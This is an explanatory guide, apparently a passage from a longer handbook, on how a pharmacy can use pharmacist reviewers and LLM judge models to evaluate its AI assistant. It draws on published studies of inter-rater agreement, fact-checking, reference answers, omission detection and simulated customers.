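Showing readers the judge's verdict first can save time, since they can go straight to the sentence it flagged. But readers' verdicts have to be independent of the judge's if they are used to test it, so on those conversations the pharmacy should reveal the judge's verdict only after the reader has recorded their own. Readers can then change their verdict, as long as the pharmacy keeps both versions and a reason for the change.

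Readers who receive only conversations that the judge has flagged can guess its verdict on every one, even if that verdict is hidden. Mixing in some unflagged conversations removes that clue and gives the pharmacists a chance to find failures the judge missed.

The pharmacy can measure how far its readers defer to the judge. It takes 40 conversations whose correct verdicts it has established, attaches a wrong verdict from the judge to 20 chosen at random, and leaves the other 20 without one. If readers make mistakes on 10% of the conversations without a verdict and 30% of those with a wrong one, the wrong verdicts are probably misleading them. However, 20 conversations per group is too few unless several readers take part. Afterwards the pharmacy should tell the readers what it did.

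### Whether readers are paying attention

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave primary care physicians AI-written drafts of replies to patients, some with planted errors. Most of the physicians missed critical mistakes, Medical Economics reported. The physicians were preparing messages to send, not grading a chatbot, so the result doesn't give a miss rate for reviewers in general. But the tasks are similar, because in both a busy expert reads fluent text that is mostly right.

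The pharmacy can plant errors too. It might take 20 acceptable conversations, remove a necessary warning from each, and mix them in with the 200 real ones. If a pharmacist catches 14 of the 20, the estimated recall is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 85%. That is too wide to rank pharmacists, but narrow enough to identify one who passes nearly everything. The planted failures should be about as hard to spot as real ones, and the pharmacy must leave them out when it calculates the assistant's failure rate. Pharmacists should know that the queue contains planted failures, but not which conversations they are. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual, which is fine if every batch contains a few.

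Asking reviewers to do less may also help. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient-physician conversations, from which researchers concluded that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. Reviewers avoid that editing if they only have to decide whether a reply fails and mark where. If the developers want corrected replies as examples, the pharmacists can write them for a small selection of failures.

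### How many readers, and who settles a disagreement

A second reader roughly doubles the pharmacist time needed. The figures below are based on the assumptions that a pharmacist needs three minutes to read and grade a conversation and four more to look things up, that two readers disagree on 15% of conversations, and that a third pharmacist needs ten minutes to settle each disagreement. A team should replace these assumptions with its own measurements.

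| Arrangement for 200 conversations | Pharmacists' time | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, from memory | 10 hours | Misses whatever the reader doesn't know or remember |
| One reader, who looks up the evidence | 23 hours | Fewer errors of knowledge; slips remain |
| The same, with a second reader for 50 conversations | 30 hours | Shows how often readers disagree, but leaves slips in the other 150 |
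| Two readers for all 200 | 52 hours | Exposes slips that only one of the readers made |

Settling the disagreements takes only five of the 52 hours, so a team that already pays for two readers saves little by skipping that step. The option in the third row is probably the best choice for routine monitoring. The fourth is worth the money for a test set that the pharmacy will use for months to choose between judges, because an error there affects every later comparison.

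Two readers can also reveal roughly how many failures both of them missed. Suppose the first pharmacist finds 20 real failures among the 200 conversations, the second finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 26. The first pharmacist caught 12 of the second's 18, or two thirds, so if they work independently, the first pharmacist's 20 are about two thirds of all the failures. In general,

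estimated total = (found by first reader × found by second reader) / found by both

which here is 20 × 18 / 12 = 30, so about four failures escaped both. The true number is probably higher, because a failure that is hard for one pharmacist to see is usually hard for the other. If neither knows about an interaction, the formula can't reveal it.

A common way to settle disagreements is to ask a third expert. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study by Tse and colleagues in which two paediatricians reviewed GPT-4's work on messages from teenage patients and their families, and a third resolved their differences. The third expert should see the evidence each reviewer marked, but not their names, since a junior pharmacist may hesitate to overrule a senior one. The pharmacy also needs to know why the first two differed before it accepts the third verdict.

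### Carelessness and differences over the standard

Experts often disagree. In the experiment by Szymanski and colleagues, the dietitians agreed with one another on 75% of comparisons and the psychologists on 72%. With only two answers to choose from, they would agree at least 50% of the time by chance, so the kappas are at most about 0.50 and 0.44.

An average like that doesn't show whether experts differ a little on everything or a great deal on one point. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found a clear case of the second kind. Three Thai bar examiners graded the same 15 essay answers, five for each of three questions. All three had the official grading regulation and a model answer. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with more than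 two raters and accounts for how far apart their marks are. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would predict.

Alpha was only 0.36 over all 15 answers. On two of the questions it was 0.75, and on the third it was −0.34. Most of the disagreement came from three answers that reached the right conclusion about a company contract without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. The regulation allows 0 to 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but it has no rule for a correct conclusion that omits the decisive section.

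Fifteen answers are too few for a precise figure, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The pattern is more informative than the figure, because the strict examiner treated the same omission the same way three times, which is unlikely to result from carelessness. The researchers deliberately kept the examiners from comparing standards beforehand, because they wanted to measure the agreement to expect when a benchmark relies on a single expert. Some practice cases and a discussion might well have exposed the gap in the regulation before the grading began.

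Judge models did not expose it either. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the same materials to 26 of them, and none consistently gave the strict examiner's low marks. Twenty-two were in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. The researchers conclude that if a team picks the judge model that agrees best with a panel of experts, it will build the majority's reading into its evaluation. The models did not always match the majority, though. On one of the three answers, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, while the three models the researchers studied most closely gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Those marks stand for "acceptable" reasoning, a category that none of the examiners had chosen. They are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, which is equally misleading, since no examiner thought the answer deserved about half marks.

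The pharmacy can usually tell which kind of disagreement it has by showing both readers the conversation again, with the passages each of them marked. If one of them writes "I missed the message about warfarin", the disagreement came from a slip. If both saw the message and still disagree about whether the customer needed a warning, they are applying different standards.

After a slip, the pharmacy corrects the verdict but doesn't change the definition. If slips are frequent, it can try shorter sessions, allow more time for long conversations, or add a second reader. If one reader still makes most of the slips after more training, the pharmacy should stop relying on that reader's unchecked verdicts.

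When reviewers disagree about the standard, as they did over mentioning alcohol to customers who ask about paracetamol, the lead pharmacist decides. The pharmacist adds the case to the written definition as an example and has someone regrade the earlier conversations that involve the same question. The team then retests its judge model, because regrading has changed some of the verdicts it measured the judge's recall against.

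Sometimes nobody has the authority to decide whether a reply is disrespectful. If six out of ten customers find it disrespectful and four don't, the pharmacy should record the split. It can still choose to treat any reply that at least four in ten customers dislike as a failure, but that is a choice about how to treat customers, and recording a unanimous "fail" would hide that choice.

### The broadcasters' review

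The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised one of the largest human reviews of AI assistants. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from what audiences search for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their sites lifted the blocks while collecting the answers.

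The organisers hid the assistants' names, and 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 to local ones, an average of about 11 each. They graded accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting. For each criterion they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists received written and video briefings, with examples showing how "some" differed from "significant". They graded each answer by the facts on the day the assistant wrote it, because facts such as a death toll may change later.

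Project teams at each broadcaster then checked that every rating of "significant" was correctly classified and backed by clear evidence. They compared similar cases and consulted the original journalist where necessary. A central team checked the data again.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Separate criteria turned out to be very useful, as the shares of answers with a significant issue show:

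| Assistant | Any criterion | Factual accuracy, excluding quotations | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 72% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 15% | 10% |

Gemini's figure in the first column is twice as high as the others', mostly because of its poor sourcing, but it had the lowest share of significant factual errors. The journalists could find many of the sourcing faults only because they compared the claims with the sources cited. In one answer, Gemini credited a claim to Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The claim came from a satirical programme, but Gemini presented it as fact.

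A developer could copy most of this design, with one change. The checks concentrated on answers that a journalist had marked as having a significant issue. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch errors the journalist missed, so the pharmacy should also send a sample of the answers that passed to a second reader. The results also contain only one rating per answer for each criterion, so they don't show how often two journalists would have disagreed, and differences between countries may partly reflect stricter or more lenient reviewers. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome because they want AI companies to treat their reporting better, and hiding the assistants' names doesn't remove that interest.

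Comparisons over time need similar care. The share of BBC answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in this one. But the organisers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants, and some of the improvement may be due to easier questions. The 45% comes from answers written in May and June 2025, so it is out of date as a description of current assistants, although Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted it in July 2026.

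### Reading disturbing material

The pharmacy's clinicians will also read messages from people who describe suicide attempts, abuse or overdoses. Social media moderators have sued over the psychological harm of viewing such material. Text may be easier to bear than images, but a developer shouldn't rely on that, particularly with real customers' messages. Distress can also affect the results, because a reader who has become numb to such messages may begin to pass replies they would have failed in the first week. Having readers regrade a few of their earlier conversations would show whether their standards have shifted.

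Reviewers should know what a batch contains before they agree to read it, and be able to stop without losing pay. The pharmacy can limit the hours they spend on distressing conversations, alternate these with ordinary ones, and offer counselling that doesn't go through the reviewer's manager. It should also ask for a second review only where one would be useful, so that fewer people have to read the worst material.

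Reviewers of recent logs may find a customer who is still in danger. Before sending out the first batch, the pharmacy has to decide whom reviewers should call and who may look up the customer's contact details.

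## Factual errors and missing information: what each method finds

Most of what the pharmacists read will be less alarming, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning. A pharmacist can check the facts in a reply against source material such as the leaflet, a reference answer that a colleague wrote in advance, or whatever is known about the medicine. These checks can give different results. A reply that copies an outdated leaflet matches the source material but conflicts with what is known about the medicine. If a reply adds a true fact that is missing from the leaflet, it fails the comparison with the leaflet even though it is correct. The team therefore has to specify in the judge prompt which comparison it wants.

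### Checking one reply claim by claim

Suppose a customer has flu and is already taking cold-and-flu sachets. They mention a liver condition and ask whether they can take paracetamol tablets as well. The assistant replies: "Yes, you can take one or two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours, up to ten in 24 hours. They're gentler on the stomach than ibuprofen, and you can take them alongside your sachets."

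A single verdict on this reply would not show which of its statements are correct. In claim-by-claim checking, a model splits the reply into separate statements, rewrites each one to make sense alone ("they" becomes "paracetamol tablets"), and gives each its own verdict.

| Claim | Checked against the leaflet | Checked against the world |
|---|---|---|
| An adult can take one or two 500 mg tablets at a time | Supported | True |
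| Doses should be four to six hours apart | Supported | True |
| An adult can take up to ten tablets in 24 hours | Contradicted, because the limit is eight | False |
| Paracetamol is gentler on the stomach than ibuprofen | Not mentioned | True |
| This customer can take the tablets alongside the sachets | Contradicted, if the judge knows that the sachets contain paracetamol | False |

The leaflet also includes a warning that people with liver problems should speak to a pharmacist or doctor first. The reply omits this warning, so there is no claim to check and no row for it in the table.

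Methods such as FActScore (2023) and RAGAS (2024) split text into claims. Google's SAFE (2024) added web search so that a model could check long answers without a supplied document. For each claim, the model writes search queries, reads the results and decides whether they support it.

Splitting an answer into separate claims makes a flag easier to act on, because the pharmacist can see which claim is wrong. It doesn't clearly make a judge more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four collections of summaries that people had already checked against the original texts. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) GPT-4o averaged 73.0% balanced accuracy when it checked separate claims and about 77% when it checked whole summaries. The prompts also differed,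 so splitting may not have caused the drop. MiniCheck, a much smaller model trained to detect errors, scored higher with separate claims (68.8%) than with whole summaries (62.5%).

Splitting a reply into separate claims can also hide an error that arises only when two claims are combined. "Take two tablets at a time" and "take them every four hours" are each acceptable alone, but a customer who follows both day and night will take twelve tablets in 24 hours. The pharmacy could have the judge check each claim and then read the whole reply for combinations like this.

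### Replies based on a document

A judge with the leaflet in its prompt has to read carefully but doesn't need to know much about medicine. Its accuracy still depends heavily on the material. In the tests by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o with one fixed prompt scored 85.1% on one set of summaries and 62.5% on another, FaithBench. FaithBench's creators deliberately made it difficult by choosing 75 articles on which automatic detectors had disagreed most. GPT-4o was one of those detectors, which probably lowered its score.

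The best ordinary judge on FaithBench, o3-mini, scored 68.8%. Tamber and colleagues raised this to 84.0% with FaithJudge. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, each by a different model, and people have marked the errors in all of them. Before the judge grades one summary, FaithJudge shows it the other nine with their marked errors. The judge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with a clear error (81%) and 27 of the 203 without one (13%). More examples mainly helped the judge catch more errors, but also slightly increased false alarms. Majority votes among several models did no better than o3-mini alone.

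A pharmacy could use this method more easily than most developers, because its customers repeatedly ask about the same leaflets. Once pharmacists have marked the errors in a few dozen replies about paracetamol, the judge can use some of those replies as examples whenever it grades another. Part of the gain may come from the judge recognising errors that several models make, so the pharmacy should also test it on errors that don't appear in the examples. The examples have to be about the same leaflet as the reply being graded, so a newly stocked medicine would have none.

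The judge was inconsistent on summaries that added true information missing from the article, like the claim about ibuprofen above, flagging 34 of 84. The human annotators also disagreed about such cases, so before measuring anything, the pharmacy should decide whether to count a true addition as a failure.

Tamber and colleagues did this work at Vectara, a company that sells AI systems to businesses and publishes a ranking of models by how often they invent things. When ten models were ranked by error rate, Vectara's existing detector put 16 of the 45 possible pairs in the opposite order to the human verdicts, while FaithJudge reversed six.

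The judges in that study are now old, but the problem persists in newer work. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a test that uses answers based on longer retrieved documents than those in earlier tests. Leading detectors still fell well short of the best possible score, and a plain judge model was competitive with more specialised methods, so the pharmacy can reasonably start with a plain judge. Chen and colleagues also found that errors in the human labels reduced detectors' performance, which is another reason to have a second pharmacist check the labels.

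### Why judges pass mistakes they would make themselves

A judge model without source material or a reference answer can miss an error that it would make itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and experts marked each answer correct or incorrect.

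One question asks for the 2023 expense of a two-year telephone lease that began on 1 April and costs $21,000 in total. The correct answer is nine months' worth, or $7,875. A judge that wrongly counts only the $3,000 paid by December would accept an answer of $3,000 and might reject the correct one.

Five of the six models then acted as judges, and Krumdick and colleagues separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The kappas below measure agreement between judge and experts when the judge marked one answer at a time.

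| Judge | Questions the judge got right, no reference | Questions the judge got wrong, no reference | Questions the judge got wrong, expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Questions that a judge gets wrong are probably harder to grade for other reasons too. But the last two columns cover the same answers to the same questions and differ only in the reference, so missing knowledge must explain most of the gap between them. Newer models would answer more of these questions correctly but would still need help with the ones they get wrong.

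Having the judge write its own answer first did not solve this problem. On the questions GPT-4o got wrong, writing an answer first left its kappa at 0.13, and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 when it had to choose between two answers. So the remedy from Zhou's experiment with mathematics problems does not replace a reference answer when the judge can't answer the question.

Judge models also tend to be too generous when they have no reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and found that their scores clustered near the top of the scale, because most answers look good in isolation. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same tendency in three languages. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings, generally bringing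 the judge closer to human graders. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge with references on a sample before using it without them.

### When the reference is the problem

Giving judge models reference answers makes them stricter, sometimes too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with official answers to legal questions passed only about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong, but rejected 15% of those they considered correct. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the official one but less specific. A judge model used by a pharmacy might likewise reject "no more than eight tablets a day" because the reference answer also gives the interval between doses.

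A reference can also omit acceptable answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people fact-check 400 answers to trivia questions. They estimated that about 30% of the answers the benchmark marked wrong were factually correct, while about 4% of those it marked correct were wrong. A match with a reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it's wrong.

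Their grader, FactForm, follows that logic. An answer that matches a reference normally passes. Otherwise, the judge model uses a short note based on Wikipedia. A model writes the note from the question alone, so a wrong answer can't bias the search towards pages that seem to support it. Claim-by-claim searching is more prone to that bias.

FactForm scores each answer from 0 to 1. On average, it took 0.082 off the score of a correct answer, while a judge that saw only the references took off 0.198. But FactForm also gave wrong answers an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.027 from the reference-only judge. The pharmacy might prefer FactForm for general health questions but the stricter reference-only judge for doses, where passing a wrong answer is worse than having a pharmacist review a correct one unnecessarily.

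A wrong reference makes judge models less accurate than having no reference at all. When Krumdick and colleagues altered expert references so that they led to a wrong result, the judges' kappa with the experts fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.69 with the original. The researchers also checked the 40 references that came with the existing benchmark, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Model-written references can still work if experts check them. GPT-4o's answers gave a kappa of 0.61 once experts had confirmed that they were correct. Each finance question and its answer took about an hour to write and check, so the pharmacy could probably save time by having a model draft references for pharmacists to correct.

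Some judge models ignore a reference answer that contradicts what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told judges to grade answers by the reference supplied. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed the instruction 98.5% of the time with the true references and 49.8% with unrelated false ones, often marking answers wrong when they matched the false reference. More detailed instructions and worked examples didn't fix the problem, but newer models were much less affected. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points on each of the four sets of questions, and a version of Qwen 3 that reasons before answering lost far less accuracy than the version that doesn't.

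Ignoring a false reference is sometimes sensible, but the pharmacy has to know whether its judge will ignore the reference or follow it. If a regulator lowered a maximum dose last month, a judge that relies on its memory may fail every reply that gives the new limit. A judge that follows its material closely can go wrong when that material is false or incomplete, as the judges did when Shah and colleagues gave them an incomplete register of standards. The pharmacy can test for both weaknesses by changing the maximum dose in a copy of the leaflet and checking whether the judge's verdicts change.

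### People and judges on medical answers

Many questions have neither a leaflet nor a reference answer to check against. One human reviewer may not be enough for these, since Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found that a single reader misses most of the errors in long medical answers.

The researchers collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and had told the chatbot to include a factual error in 140 of them. They split the answers into sections, usually a paragraph or a list item, and kept the 1,741 that all readers agreed contained a claim. The 20 people who did the first reading were AI researchers, students in medical training and medical professionals. A judge model, GPT-5, graded the same sections without source material.

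The first readers seldom agreed on an error, and they unanimously judged only six sections wrong. Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections to adjudicators, mostly because the readers disagreed with one another or with the judge. Each section went to at least one doctor, who relied on existing knowledge, and at least one fact-checker, who had passed a skills test and looked for evidence. The adjudicators also read the comments from the first readers and the judge.

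Recall here is the share of adjudicator-upheld errors that a grader had flagged. For the fresh runs, the table gives the median of nine.

| Grader | Recall, doctors' verdicts | Precision, doctors' verdicts | Recall, fact-checkers' verdicts | Precision, fact-checkers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One first reader | 21% | 87% | 20% | 75% |
| GPT-5, the run used to choose sections | 71% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
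| GPT-5, fresh runs | 67% | 82% | 74% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, fresh runs | 59% | 83% | 65% | 81% |

People were usually right when they flagged an error, but they flagged few. The missed errors weren't all trivial, since doctors rated 35% of the sections they reviewed as containing a major error before they took the comments into account. If readers missed errors independently, it would take five or six of them to match the judge's 71%. In practice it would probably take more, because people tend to miss the same subtle errors.

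However, the design favours the judge. An error could enter the answer key only if a person or model had flagged it. Every section that GPT-5 alone had flagged went to the adjudicators, so any new error it found could count in its favour. Almost all of the 907 sections that never reached an adjudicator counted as correct, including any with an error that both GPT-5 and the readers had missed. If GPT-5 shares a false belief with the chatbot, as the judges in Krumdick's experiment often did, this method is unlikely to reveal it.

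The fresh runs test part of this advantage, because their flags were not used to choose the sections. Recall and precision both fell, but recall stayed far above the human level. The measured precision may be too low, since some of the judge's new flags were probably real errors that no adjudicator had seen. GPT-5's recall may still be too high, because the model tends to find the same errors in each run, so Gemini's recall of 59–65% is a more cautious estimate for a new judge.

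Fluent but mistaken comments from GPT-5 could also have persuaded some of the doctors who adjudicated. They found an error in 65% of cases before taking the comments into account and in another 20% afterwards. The first readers were also at a disadvantage because their instructions told them not to check citations, while the doctors' instructions listed invented publications as an example of a minor error. About a fifth of the sections with upheld errors had comments about citations. The readers' true recall on the errors they were asked to find was therefore probably above 20%, though this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

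The adjudicators' verdicts were not very consistent either. Pairs of doctors who reviewed the same section agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05. At least one doctor found an error in nearly all these sections, so most of the agreement could have arisen by chance. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Most sections had only one adjudicator of each kind, so a difference of a few points between graders means little.

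The most useful result for a team that plans to test its own judge is that GPT-5's precision was 2% when Cecil and Freedman skipped adjudication and used only the sections on which the first readers agreed. A team relying on those labels would have rejected the judge for raising false alarms, although adjudicators later upheld most of its flags. Before the pharmacy blames its judge for flagging replies that a pharmacist had passed, it should have a second pharmacist review a sample of them.

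The first readers missed most of the errors, even those with medical training. Taking the doctors' verdicts as correct, the medical professionals found 12%, the students 22% and the AI researchers 37%. These rates aren't directly comparable because the groups read different sections. The students and researchers also had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory, which may explain part of the difference. An overall rating was a poor substitute for reading section by section, because most of the longer answers that readers had rated as fully accurate contained at least one section with an error.

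Cecil and Freedman also applied their method to MedExpert, a collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health that specialists had labelled. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the collection treated as correct, and doctors upheld 51 of those flags (78%). Some concerned minor matters that the original labels may not have been meant to cover, such as how to classify a cheese that pregnant women can eat. Others could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis. The doctors also reviewed 59 sections where only the specialists had recorded an error, and confirmed 32 of them. The judge therefore found many additional errors, but using it instead of the specialists would have missed others.

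### A study in which experts did better

Agarwal, Jin and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *MEDHALU* (2026). They had GPT-3.5 write answers to real health questions, most with a deliberate error, and asked 30 people with medical degrees, 30 laypeople and three models to find the wrong ones. A grader that failed every answer would be right 74% of the time, so macro-F1 is a fairer measure than accuracy. It combines precision and recall, counts the two verdicts equally and gives a perfect grader a score of 1.

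| Source of the questions | Experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health articles | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Questions to a medical library | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Questions about medicines | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The judges are the most obvious reason for the difference. GPT-4 is several generations older than GPT-5, and the other two models were older or weaker than GPT-4. The errors were also easier for an expert to notice. One answer blamed pneumonia mainly on cold weather and dairy products, which a doctor would reject immediately. Cecil and Freedman's readers had to find a wrong phrase in a long answer that was otherwise correct.

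The experts' scores also warrant some caution. Agarwal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the intended labels when they validated the collection, which is hard to reconcile with scores as low as 0.57. Still, the study shows that experts can contribute something a judge lacks, since GPT-4's macro-F1 improved by 6.3% when the researchers added the experts' reasoning to the prompt.

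For long replies with subtle errors, the more recent evidence favours having a current judge model check the replies first and a pharmacist decide whether its flags are right. The pharmacist should still read some of the replies that the judge model passed.

### Finding what is missing

Most of the errors discussed so far leave something in the reply that a judge can quote. Judges are much worse at finding a missing warning, which leaves nothing to quote. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this in notes that AI systems write for doctors after listening to a consultation. They made pairs of notes that differed in one respect. In 293 pairs, one note lacked a fact established in the consultation, such as an allergy, and in another 202, one note contained an invented or altered fact.

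They first measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than the good one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. They tested eight versions of the judge, varying whether the prompt asked about missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times. These versions scored 0.79–0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50–0.63 on omissions. A second family of models showed the same pattern.

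In practice a judge sees only one note, which is harder. Two of the versions instructed to check completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. The others flagged few notes of either kind. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and using an automatic prompt optimiser mostly changed how many notes the judge flagged, not how well it separated good notes from bad. Extra reasoning improved results with some prompts, but the gap between omissions and other errors remained.

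The likely explanation is that "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues therefore turned the question into a series of smaller ones:

1. A model reads the consultation, but not the note, and lists the facts that the note should record.
2. A second check removes unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as present, partly present or absent.
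4. A program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. It found 39.7% of the omissions of critical facts. A single long prompt that told one model to list and check the facts itself, with plenty of room to reason, found 36.9% of all omissions and 58.9% of the critical ones, but also flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. The single prompt cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the first procedure, but gave only a score. The first procedure named the missing fact, so a reviewer could check it in seconds.

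Both methods did much better than a judge that could barely tell the notes apart, but they still missed most omissions. Suppose the same rates held for the pharmacy, and 100 of its 1,000 conversations lacked a warning. The single prompt would find 37 of them and raise 56 false alarms, while the longer procedure would find 25 and raise 24 false alarms.

Both the list and the separate verdicts matter. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose only from 0.570 to 0.634. With a verdict on each fact, it reached 0.786. Averaging those verdicts loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, averaging found 7.6% of the omissions and the rule about critical facts found 20.6%. The list also has to be selective. When the rule included moderately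 important facts, it found 59.0% of omissions but flagged 35.7% of complete notes, because good notes leave out many such details.

Fox's company, Composo, evaluates AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary judges fail and a better method exists. The team did include the judge from its own production system, though, and it scored only 0.518 on omissions. A more serious limitation is that the researchers removed the missing facts themselves, and no outside clinician has confirmed that the gaps would matter in practice. The thresholds chosen on the test pairs no longer worked on 261 notes from commercial products. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission but also 44.2% of the notes that reviewers had cleared. After the researchers chose a new threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the cleared notes. Any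 team that copies the method will have to set the threshold on its own conversations.

The pharmacy has one advantage over a medical scribe, because its pharmacists are already building a list of interactions. For the customer on warfarin who asks about a sore back, the judge's question might be:

> The customer takes warfarin, and the reply suggests ibuprofen. The pharmacy requires a warning that this combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. Does the reply give that warning? Return "present" and quote the sentence, or return "absent".

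That is much easier than asking whether the reply left anything out. A conversation might call for three or four such questions instead of 38, so the pharmacy could do better than Fox and colleagues, although nobody has tested this. The judge still has to recognize that "my blood thinner" may mean warfarin. The pharmacy also needs a rule for warnings that appear in an unexpected place. Both of Fox's methods almost always missed an omission when the same fact remained elsewhere in the note, and a customer may not remember a warning from ten messages earlier.

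People miss omissions too, but apparently no more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues report that in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewing drafts with planted errors caught about a quarter to a third of each kind. Reviewers in other studies found 25% to 92% of omissions, depending on the task and whether they had the source in front of them.

A list of required warnings can't replace the ordinary check for false statements, because a reply can contain every required warning and still give the wrong dose. In Fox's tests, the longer procedure scored only 0.661 on added or altered facts. The pharmacy should therefore run one judge for missing warnings and another for wrong statements.

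### What simulated users add

A simulated customer can draw out factual errors but doesn't detect them. Real logs may contain few questions about ibuprofen during breastfeeding, for example. A simulated customer can ask about it in twenty ways, then ask a follow-up question that the leaflet doesn't answer, when the assistant is more likely to invent an answer.

Simulated conversations make omissions easier to grade. The pharmacy writes the customer's brief, so it knows before the test starts that the customer takes warfarin and has a liver condition. A pharmacist can attach the required warnings to the brief, so the judge only has to check whether the replies include them, not work out which ones apply. The pharmacy can reuse each brief in many conversations, so an hour of the pharmacist's time covers more conversations than it would with real logs.

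The simulated customer's brief should keep it from hinting at the information being tested. If the customer asks "isn't ibuprofen risky with warfarin?", almost any assistant will give the warning and pass the test.

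## Tasks left undone and rules broken

An assistant that gives every warning correctly may still promise a refund and never issue it. The transcript is poor evidence of this failure, because judges tend to believe a confident closing message. The payments database is better evidence, but the pharmacy must first decide what it should contain when the conversation ends.

### Writing down the intended result

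For the customer whose tablets arrived crushed, the test starts with a copy of the database in which order 4471 is paid for, delivered and not refunded. A developer specifies the correct action, a refund of £6.40 to the original card, and a program applies it to a second copy to produce the intended final state. The assistant then talks to the simulated customer and works on the first copy, and the program compares the two copies.

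Comparing whole databases catches errors that checking only for the refund would miss. If the assistant issued the refund but also cancelled the customer's next order, a program that checked only order 4471 would miss the cancellation. The comparison has to ignore details that can legitimately vary, such as the time of the refund.

τ-bench works in this way, with one addition. As Seshadri and colleagues describe the scoring, the assistant's messages must also contain any information the task requires, and a program searches for the exact text. Newer tests apply the same principle to more kinds of task. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) has 1,000 tasks in ten domains, about six times as many tasks as τ-bench. *τ²-Bench* has grown into τ³-bench, which adds a bank with 698 internal documents and simulated phone calls. On the calls, voice assistants from three companies completed 31–51% of tasks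 with clear audio and 26–38% with realistic noise and interruptions. They often misheard a name or email address, could not confirm the caller's identity, and so could do nothing else. The database shows only that the task failed, so someone still has to examine the call to find out why.

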